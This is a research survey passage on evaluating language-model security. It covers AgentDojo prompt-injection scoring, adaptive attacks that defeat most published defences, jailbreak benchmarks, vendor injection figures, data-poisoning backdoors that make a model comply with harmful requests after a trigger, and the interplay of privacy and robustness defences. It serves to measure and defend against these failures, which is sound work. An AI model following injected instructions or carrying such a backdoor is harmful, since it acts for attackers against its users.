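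### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark with the hotel-review problem. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 tasks for users and 27 goals for attackers, then paired every task with every goal in the same setting:

$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629 \text{ cases}.$$

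In each case, the agent works on the user's task and comes across the attacker's text in something it reads, such as an email or a bill. A program then checks the simulated accounts and files to see whether, for example, money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge.

They report three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

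An agent that did nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, so that score means little without the other two. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues attributed this to weak models failing at the attacker's task even when they tried to carry it out. Every model of that time completed fewer than 66 percent of the tasks when there was no attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25 percent of cases, and in 8 percent with a detector added.

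Developers have since replaced all those models, but the benchmark is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes a study that used it to test 13 models from six providers, and according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it now has more than 900 combinations of task and goal. The benchmark can also run each attacker goal as an ordinary user request to check whether the agent can do it at all. If the agent can't, its failure to do it for an attacker is not evidence of security.

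The attackers' goals in AgentDojo include sending money to a stranger, booking an expensive hotel and mailing out a security code, which is also a leak. Each counts as one success, so a single score combines leaks and wrong decisions unless the tester sorts the cases by goal.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Debenedetti and colleagues supplied AgentDojo with a generic attack, a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's, and expected other researchers to add adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences of four types: added instructions that restate the model's real task or forbid harmful answers, extra training on known attacks, separate detector models, and checks that depend on something the attacker does not know. Some defences were for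 jailbreaks and others for prompt injection.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. One automated method follows gradients, another trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success, and a third has a language model revise earlier attempts based on their results. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and 20,000 dollars in prizes. They gave the automated attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken at all.

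Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved more than 90 percent against most of them. The attacker that learned from rewards succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks. The results below come from 80 AgentDojo cases with at most 800 attempts on each, except the figures for completed user tasks, which cover the whole benchmark.

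| Model | Added defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard, a detector | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72.2% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting, which marks trusted text | 76.3% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
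| Llama 3.3 70B | MELON, which runs the model twice | 57.7% | 23% | 95% | 13 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | None beyond its special training | 73.2% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

(The medians leave out cases that the search never broke.) GPT-5 Mini without any defence shows most clearly that fixed attacks can understate a model's vulnerability. It resisted the fixed attack in every case, but the search broke three cases in four. PIGuard partly protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks for its users.

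The MELON result gives some idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. Against Llama 3.3, the fixed attack succeeded in 23 percent of cases. The search succeeded in 76 percent without knowledge of the defence and in 95 percent with it, so most of the improvement came from trying again and learning from failures. A hospital is therefore unlikely to get much protection from keeping its defences secret.

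People did better than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favours the participants, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had one run. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 percent.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, which they tested in different ways. In the tests of detectors, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score, which an outsider writing to a hospital might not see. They left out designs such as CaMeL that plan an agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted, because the design itself would block the attacks in most of their cases, though they note that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. The study is strong evidence against testing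 with fixed attacks, but it does not show that every kind of defence fails.

### Repeated attempts

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of cases in which at least one of several attempts succeeds, and the two can differ greatly. In one challenge of the contest, only 0.2 percent of the submissions against a version of GPT-5 Mini worked, yet the participants beat every challenge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, as with repeated attempts to extract a memorised text. A 2 percent chance per attempt becomes 18 percent over ten attempts and about 87 percent over 100, and the outsider who writes to the hospital can send 100 messages with little more effort than one.

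Real attempts are seldom independent, so a tester cannot safely calculate the success rate after many attempts from the success rate per attempt. Suppose an agent has ten tasks and each attack has a 2 percent chance of succeeding on any one of them. After 100 attempts per task, the attacker should have succeeded on about 87 percent of the tasks. If the chance is instead 20 percent on one task and zero on the other nine, the average is still 2 percent per attempt, but after 100 attempts per task the attacker has succeeded on only 10 percent of the tasks. An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than this calculation predicts.

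Published figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 percent for ten and 99 percent for 100, so some cases were evidently much harder to break than others.

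### What developers publish about prompt injection

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests. These cards have become more informative about prompt injection, but their figures depend heavily on the environment in which the model works. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with additional safeguards.

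Results depend so much on the setting that a figure is hard to use without it. The Decoder presents the Opus 4.5 results as a general benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, but VentureBeat says the same numbers are for coding environments and reports a rate of zero for computer use with extended reasoning. A buyer also cannot directly compare Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's for GPT-5, because the developers chose different measures. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card gives success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI's reports resistance to attempted jailbreaks.

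Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, compares models on one test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5 and 5.5 percent. The gap between the two models grows from 0.3 percentage points after one attempt to 3.5 after 15, so the longer test separates them better. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these comparisons about its own product, so a buyer would want someone else to repeat them.

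According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the same card reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. That is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent encounters online, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The result also depends on how hard the attackers tried, and the history of fixed attacks is a reason for caution. The Decoder adds that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

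### Baseline failures and resistance to attack

Models also break their owners' rules when nobody is attacking them, and a plain attack success rate includes those failures. Villa and colleagues' definition of an attacker's advantage subtracts them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, does much the same for jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight models whose parameters anyone can download, first in plain words and then in versions reworked with known jailbreak techniques. A panel of language models judged each answer against a written standard. For most types of harm, an answer breaks the standard if it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gives practical help with it.

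The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap,

$$\text{gap} = N_{\text{baseline}} - N_{\text{attack}},$$

where $N$ is the share of answers that keep to the standard. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent without attacks to 18.65 percent with them, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The two conditions lead to quite different conclusions about particular types of harm. Violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe answers to plain requests, at 1.56 percent, but the rate rose to 16.67 percent under attack, the largest gap of all. A developer who had tested only plain requests would have thought it the safest of the eleven categories.

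For privacy, another of the categories, unsafe answers rose only from 17.71 to 20.60 percent. The overall gap therefore overstates how much these jailbreaks increased unsafe answers about privacy and understates how much they increased those about violent crime. A hospital concerned mainly with patient privacy would learn more from the high baseline than from either gap.

The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, while three larger ones had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet explain the negative gaps. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or they may have failed to understand the reworked requests, in which case they were safe for the same reason as AgentDojo's weaker agents. The judges may also have misclassified the answers.

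Errors by the judges are a serious problem for this benchmark. On answers that people had labelled, the judges missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. These rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. If they did, the judges would have reported at least 37.9 percent of all answers as unsafe, even if every answer were safe, but they reported only 18.65 percent. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the rates of unsafe answers as precise. The benchmark also does not adapt its attacks to each model's replies, so a persistent attacker could probably achieve more than these gaps suggest.

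### How few poisoned documents are enough

Testers can also use paired comparisons to measure a backdoor, by adding the trigger to one copy of each prompt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* to study how much training data an attacker has to control. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the largest model in the study, which trained on 260 billion tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

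They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each version received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in its training data. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger and to write normally otherwise.

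To measure the effect, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every size of model by the end of training, but attacks with 100 documents failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

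This is consistent with the older result by Kearns and colleagues that ties a model's error to the share of examples an attacker controls. That result concerns the error over all inputs, which a backdoor barely affects because ordinary inputs do not contain the trigger.

Producing gibberish is closer to an availability failure than to a wrong decision, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with more specific behaviour. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished assistant, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. In the second experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

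They scored these backdoors in three ways. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce normal behaviour. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar phrase that produce normal behaviour, which matters because users would be more likely to discover a backdoor by accident if it also responded to similar phrases. Both accuracies stayed high, and the poisoned Llama model did about as well on standard ability tests as one trained without the poisoned examples.

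The experiments do not show whether such an attack would work on a commercial assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and their largest model was small by commercial standards. Teaching a model more complicated behaviour might also take more documents.

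The researchers could measure all this because they had chosen the triggers. A hospital that buys a model does not know whether the model has a backdoor or which phrase would trigger it. If the trigger were any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities, and a test set of a few thousand ordinary messages would almost certainly not contain the right one.

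## Whether a defence against one failure protects against the other

After measuring both failures, the hospital may want to reduce them. A defence against one might also reduce the other, or it might make the other worse. Researchers have reported both effects, though seldom on the kind of language model the hospital would use today.

### Removing duplicates and limiting outputs

A simple way to reduce leaks is to remove repeated records from the training data. Developers search for identical or nearly identical passages and keep one copy of each. Hayes and colleagues found that repeating the training data in extra passes made their membership attack more successful. In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) also name duplicates as one reason that models reproduce training data word for word.

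Even without duplicates in its training data, a model may memorise a record it has seen only once, particularly an unusual one. Removing duplicates also does little to prevent wrong decisions. It might delete some of a poisoner's documents if they were near copies of one another, but it would not affect the man with the rash, whose message was never in the training data.

Developers can also limit what the outputs reveal. The hospital could hide the assistant's confidence scores or make them less informative. One method, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal scores $g_i$ by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

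$$p_i = \frac{e^{g_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves the model's confidence towards an even split without changing its choice. If the assistant chooses between two options and $T$ is 10, confidences of 0.99 and 0.85 become 0.61 and 0.54. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that higher temperatures made membership inference less accurate, but their attack only compared the scaled confidence with a threshold. An insurer who knew $T$ and saw the exact scores could recover the original 0.99 and 0.85 by multiplying the log-odds by 10. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports that existing defences against membership inference were less effective than earlier tests had suggested.

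Hiding the scores may make it slightly harder for the man with the rash to find a wording that works, but any wording that worked before will still work.

Blurring scores can cause ordinary errors if another part of the system depends on them. Before answering a question, many assistants score stored documents by their similarity to it and look up the highest-scoring ones. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds differentially private noise to those scores. In one test, the language model Gemma 3 12B answered 55.46 percent of questions correctly without noise and 39.44 percent with noise at $\varepsilon = 1$. The baseline was about 46 percent, presumably for the model without any documents, so the noisy lookup was worse than no lookup. Accuracy recovered to as much as 54.98 percent at $\varepsilon = 100$, but that setting offers no practical privacy guarantee because one record can make an observation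 $e^{100}$ times as likely.

### Training with differential privacy

To train a model with differential privacy, developers change the training algorithm. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters the opposite way. Private training adds three steps.

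1. The algorithm clips each example's gradient. If the gradient is longer than a limit $C$, the algorithm shortens it to $C$. With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.4 stays as it is. No single example can then shift the sum of the gradients by more than $C$.
2. The algorithm adds random noise to the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $zC$ in every parameter, which hides whether any particular example contributed.
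3. The developer accounts for the total. Each update reveals a little about the data, and a program called a privacy accountant combines the losses from all updates into one $\varepsilon$ and one $\delta$. The total is lower if the algorithm picks its batches at random, because an observer then cannot know which updates used a given record.

With $B$ examples in a batch and a step size $\eta$, each update is

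$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left[\sum_{i} g_i \,\min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, z^2C^2 I)\right].$$

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used this method at Google to train a language model with one billion parameters from scratch. They made 100,000 updates with $z$ at about 0.61 and roughly 518,000 sequences in each batch. The batches are this large because of the noise. Noise of $0.61C$ in each of a billion parameters has a total length of about $19{,}000C$. The clipped gradients of 518,000 sequences can add up to as much as $518{,}000C$ if they all point the same way, but those of 1,000 sequences can add up to at most $1{,}000C$, far less than the noise.

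The finished model has a guarantee of $\varepsilon \leq 2$ and $\delta \leq 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. An attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent could therefore detect at most about 0.74 percent of the training sequences. An insurer who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that a sequence was in the data could raise that estimate to at most about 45 percent.

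However, the guarantee is per sequence, and a person's data may fill several. Sinha and colleagues note that repeated sequences count separately and that their training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though the number was below three for most sources. The values of $\varepsilon$ add up across sequences, so a text that fills two has an $\varepsilon$ of 4, and one that fills seven has an $\varepsilon$ of 14, which no longer restricts an attacker at all at that false-positive rate. A hospital that used this method would need to remove duplicates first and calculate the guarantee per patient instead of per message.

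Sinha and colleagues also searched for memorised text by running the usual extraction test on about a million training passages, counting both exact matches and continuations that differed from the original by up to 10 percent. They found neither, although every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount. If the passages were a fair sample, the true rate is below about three in a million, at 95 percent confidence.

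VaultGemma, which was trained privately, is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.24 percent, compared with 39.75 percent for Gemma 3 1B and 6 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, from 2019. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, VaultGemma scored 39.09 percent, Gemma 3 1B 61.04 and GPT-2 47.91. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

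VaultGemma also gets more facts wrong than Gemma 3 1B when it writes freely. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the models on FactScore, which measures the share of a model's statements that are true. On topics in artificial intelligence, VaultGemma scored 43.2 percent and Gemma 3 1B scored 51.9 percent. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 percent and Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4 percent.

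These errors happen without any attacker, so they are not wrong decisions in the sense used here, and Villa and colleagues' measure of an attacker's advantage would subtract them. They can still harm patients, such as one with chest pain whose message the assistant ranked too low. They may also affect some groups more than others. Duddu and colleagues report that private training widens the gap in accuracy between majority and minority groups, and that a stricter privacy guarantee widens it further.

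Some weaker protections don't reduce accuracy. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, standard measures against overfitting (fitting the training data more closely than new data) made the LiRA attack much less effective and the models more accurate. Transfer learning, in which developers start from a model already trained on other data, weakened the attack further. These measures don't guarantee protection, but the hospital has good reason to try them before it accepts a less accurate model.

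### Adversarial training can increase leakage

To make a model resist altered inputs, developers can train it on the worst ones they can find. This is adversarial training. With $A(x)$ again standing for the allowed variants of an input, it looks for

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} \ell\big(h_\theta(x'),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum finds the variant of each training example on which the model does worst. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that variant. With images, the usual method changes a training image in small steps that raise the loss, returning the colour values to the allowed range after each step. The model then learns to give the altered image its original label. As in testing, the search may miss the worst variant, so adversarial training offers no guarantee.

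Song and colleagues measured how this affects membership inference. They trained some image classifiers normally and others with methods meant to resist adversarial examples, then attacked both. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and the Yale collection of faces. "Regularised" means that training included a penalty to make the model treat original and altered images more alike. The last column gives the accuracy of the most successful membership attack, where guessing would score 50 percent.

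| Data | Training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on altered new images | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.01% | 0% | 57.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.25% | 46.61% | 75.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 92.18% | 4.14% | 57.12% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 90.88% | 68.06% | 64.49% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, regularised | 86.98% | 78.65% | 51.49% |
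| Yale faces | Ordinary | 98.25% | 2.92% | 55.85% |
| Yale faces | Adversarial | 96.69% | 77.63% | 68.83% |
| Yale faces | Adversarial, regularised | 94.75% | 88.52% | 63.14% |

On all three datasets, adversarial training made the model much harder to fool but also made it easier for an attacker to infer which images it was trained on. This is probably because robustness did not carry over well from training images to new ones. The CIFAR-10 model resisted adversarial alterations on 96 percent of its training images but only 47 percent of new ones. If the model stays confident when an image is slightly altered, an attacker therefore has evidence that the image was in the training set. When Song and colleagues removed some training images and retrained the models, the robust model's confidence changed more than the ordinary model's.

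Leakage grew as models were trained to withstand larger changes to their inputs. When training allowed each colour value to change by up to two, four or eight steps, the membership attack on CIFAR-10 was right 66.5, 72.4 and 75.7 percent of the time, respectively. Robust training also increased leakage in a model that recognises activities such as walking from a smartphone's motion sensors, where the attack's accuracy rose from 55.4 to 60.1 percent.

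A single score could hide this. Song and colleagues define membership advantage as twice the attack's lead over guessing. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 14.9 percent for the ordinary model to 51.3 percent for the adversarially trained one. Suppose a developer scores each model by averaging its accuracy on altered images with 100 minus its membership advantage. The ordinary model scores $(0 + 85.1)/2$, or about 42.6, and the adversarially trained one scores $(46.6 + 48.7)/2$, or about 47.6. The developer would report a five-point improvement even though membership advantage had more than tripled.

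NIST's taxonomy recommends evaluating such attributes together for any new defence and plotting them against each other. It does not count a method as an improvement if it does better on one attribute but worse on another. To follow this recommendation, the hospital would need two scores for the same model. If two teams tested different versions of the assistant, they could miss the conflict, and averaging the scores would also hide it.

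The regularised models in the table show that a model can become more robust without leaking more. On Fashion-MNIST, the regularised model was much more robust than the ordinary one and leaked less, but its ordinary accuracy was about five percentage points lower. On the Yale faces, regularisation reduced the leak, but the regularised model still leaked more than the ordinary one.

Song and colleagues found another exception among methods that verify a model's robustness by calculating its worst case during training. On Fashion-MNIST, none of the three methods they tried leaked more than ordinary training. They attribute this to the models learning the training data poorly. One model classified only 75 percent of its training images correctly. When they trained a model with one of these methods on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, few enough for it to fit them well, the leak was again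 larger than with ordinary training. They leave open whether the conflict is fundamental or specific to the training methods of the time.

The membership attacks in these experiments were simple by later standards. In most tests, Song and colleagues applied one confidence threshold to every image and reported average accuracy. Attacks such as LiRA, which use a separate test for each record, are much stronger, so the figures probably understate how much both kinds of model leak.

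### Whether private training makes models easier to fool

Evidence on whether private training protects against altered inputs is less consistent. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that privately trained networks were in some settings more vulnerable to altered inputs than ordinary ones. Their measures included gradient-based attacks, the distance from an input to the model's decision boundary, and performance on corrupted images. They also tested clipping and noise separately and found that these could make a model either more or less robust.

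A boundary closer to the training examples would explain the added vulnerability, because a smaller change could push an input across it. Duddu and colleagues cite evidence that private training moves the boundary closer and makes the loss less smooth. In the hospital, a privately trained assistant might rank a message about a rash correctly but make a mistake after fewer changes of wording than an assistant trained without privacy.

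A weak test could easily make privately trained models look less vulnerable to adversarial examples than ordinary ones. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) points out that private training can obscure a model's gradients, as some failed defences against these examples did. The paper gets around this by making adversarial examples on one model and trying them on another. Examples made on ordinary models worked better against private models than examples made on private models did against ordinary ones, which suggests that private models are more vulnerable.

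Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, report the opposite result for well-chosen settings. With $\varepsilon = 2$ on CIFAR-10, their private model classified 90 percent of ordinary images correctly. It classified 72 percent correctly under one type of attack, 9 percentage points more than a model trained without privacy, and 69 percent under another, 16 points more. They found that the result depended on the clipping and noise settings, the training algorithm and whether the model had first trained on public data.

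That last condition weakens the privacy claim, because the guarantee covers only the data used in the private stage. Sinha and colleagues warn that the model may already have memorised sensitive parts of any unprotected data it learned from earlier. This matters little for a model first trained on a standard collection of public photographs, but more for a language model whose earlier training text came from across the web. Bu and Zhang's result still shows that private training need not make a model easier to fool. Together with the earlier findings, it means the hospital could not predict a privately trained assistant's robustness from its $\varepsilon$ and would have to test it.

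### Predicting cross-effects

Duddu and colleagues suggest that a defence affects other risks by changing how much a model overfits or memorises its training data. Their survey lists factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as the amount of training data, the size of the model and how differently it behaves on records from inside and outside the training set. To predict how a defence will affect another risk, a researcher checks how both relate to each factor. If the two relationships have the same direction, the defence should increase the risk, and if they have opposite directions, the defence should reduce it.

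The method needs a good deal of judgment. In the survey's summary, adversarial training and membership inference share six factors. Two of them, the size of the model and the differences in its behaviour between training records and others, suggest more leakage, while the other four suggest less. Simply counting the factors would wrongly predict less leakage. Duddu and colleagues correctly predict more because they treat some factors as dominant, including the differences in behaviour that most membership attacks exploit. They say that choosing the dominant factor takes expert knowledge, so it is hard to know how well the method would predict a result that nobody has measured.

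The theory led to two new predictions, both reportedly supported by experiments. One is that training a model to treat groups of people equally makes it harder to reconstruct confidential inputs. The other concerns what explanations of a model's decisions reveal about its training data as a whole. Neither prediction links a leak to a wrong decision caused by an attacker, so neither tests the part of the theory that matters most here.

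The survey also describes a conflict between defending against poisoning and preventing leaks. Developers can try to remove planted training examples by deleting unusual ones, since planted examples often look unusual. Unusual records are also the ones a model memorises most, but after developers delete them and retrain, the model memorises other records, which become easier to identify than before. A hospital that deleted its oddest messages to defend against poisoning might therefore expose patients whose messages had previously been safe. The deleted messages might also include genuine ones from patients with rare conditions.

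*Amulet* (2025), which builds on the survey, presents a software library for testing how defences and risks interact. It still lists adversarial training raising privacy risk as an example of an unintended interaction, and notes that there is no comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind such interactions.

That gap matters most for current language models. The tests of VaultGemma and ScoreShield used fairly recent language models, but they measured ordinary errors, not resistance to an attacker. The main results of Song and colleagues and of Bu and Zhang come from image classifiers. Developers now train language models on examples of prompt injection and jailbreaks, which resembles adversarial training. Whether this also makes the training data easier to identify is an open question.

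### Using noise to protect decisions

The mathematics of differential privacy can also protect decisions directly. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduces PixelDP, a defence that treats the pixels of an image somewhat like the records in a database. It ensures that a small change to the image barely affects the model's average scores.

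It does this with a layer inside the model that adds random noise. The system runs the model many times on the same image, with new noise each time, and picks the label with the highest average score. If the noise is large enough for a given size of change, no label's average score can rise or fall by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, leaving aside the small allowance $\delta$. The attacker's best hope is to lower the leading label's score by that factor and raise a rival's by the same factor. The decision is therefore safe if

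$$s_{\text{top}} > e^{2\varepsilon}\, s_{\text{rival}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the highest average score must be at least 2.72 times any other, so averages of 0.7 and 0.2 pass. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is 7.39, and the same scores fail. The system can only estimate the averages, but the developer can make the chance of a mistaken certificate as small as they like by using more runs. Unlike a test against a known attack, a certificate holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the allowed size of change.

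In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a tighter guarantee for a closely related method, randomised smoothing. The system adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of that label and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other. The decision cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is shorter than

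$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so

$$R = 0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64.$$

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's colour values, which range from 0 to 1. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, an attacker limited to a length of 0.64 could change one colour value by 64 percent of its range, or all 3,072 values by just under three steps out of 255. Changing every value by eight steps would give a length of 1.74, which the certificate does not cover. More noise would widen the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but it also blurs the image and lowers the model's confidence in its label. The man with the rash changes words,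 and this measure of length does not obviously apply to them.

PixelDP uses a privacy technique to prevent wrong decisions, but it does not also protect the hospital against information leaks. Song and colleagues tested a PixelDP classifier for CIFAR-10 that Lecuyer and colleagues had provided. Membership inference was 64.43 percent accurate against it and 55.85 percent accurate against an ordinary classifier. PixelDP's guarantee applies to changes in the input to a finished model. It does not limit the effect of a training record on the model's parameters, so an insurer can still exploit that effect.

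A designer who wants both privacy and robustness guarantees has to provide for each separately. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) combines differential privacy, adversarial training and a PixelDP check at each prediction, and gives the robustness check its own parameters, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\delta_r$. An evaluator would likewise have to examine the training data for privacy and the inputs for robustness, even though the formulas look almost the same.

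### Robust statistics and altered training data

The strongest theoretical case that one protection can provide the other comes from statistics. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to turn a robust estimator into a differentially private one. An estimator is a rule for calculating a figure, such as a mean, from data. It is robust if the figure stays close to the truth even when an attacker has corrupted some of the data. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou published a similar conversion in 2023.

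A median illustrates the idea. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the median bill of 101 patients without revealing anyone's bill. It gives every possible amount a score $s$, the smallest number of bills that someone would have to change to make that amount the median. It then picks an amount at random, with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-\varepsilon s/2}.$$

Changing one patient's bill changes each score by at most 1, so no amount becomes more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to be published. The published figure is therefore differentially private. It is also likely to be accurate, because the median is robust. Someone would have to change 20 bills to move the median to the bill 20 places higher in the sorted list, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ that amount is about one 22,000th as likely to be published as the true median. The method would not work for an average, because one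 false bill, if it can be arbitrarily large, can move an average to any higher amount. None of those amounts would have a score above 1, so the published figure would be close to random.

Hopkins and colleagues obtain private estimators with nearly the best possible accuracy for problems such as finding the mean and covariance of high-dimensional data. The same estimators are also robust to corrupted data. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the result to estimating a property of the dataset itself rather than of the population it came from.

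The conversion is still needed because robustness alone does not guarantee privacy. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Differential privacy must hold for every possible dataset, whereas robustness guarantees make sense only under assumptions about what honest data look like. Privacy also requires hiding changes in normal records, while a robust estimator only has to withstand abnormal ones. For example, the true median bill resists false entries well, but publishing it without any randomness discloses one patient's exact bill.

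These results would not help against the man with the rash, who changes only the input $x$ to a finished model and leaves the training data and the parameters $\theta$ alone. In robust estimation, the attacker alters some of the data used to calculate the estimate. Differential privacy also compares data sets that differ in some of their records, which is why the two theories fit together. In machine learning, those records correspond to the training data, and the attacker corresponds to someone who poisons that data. The man's attack has no equivalent for a median, which takes no further input after it is calculated.

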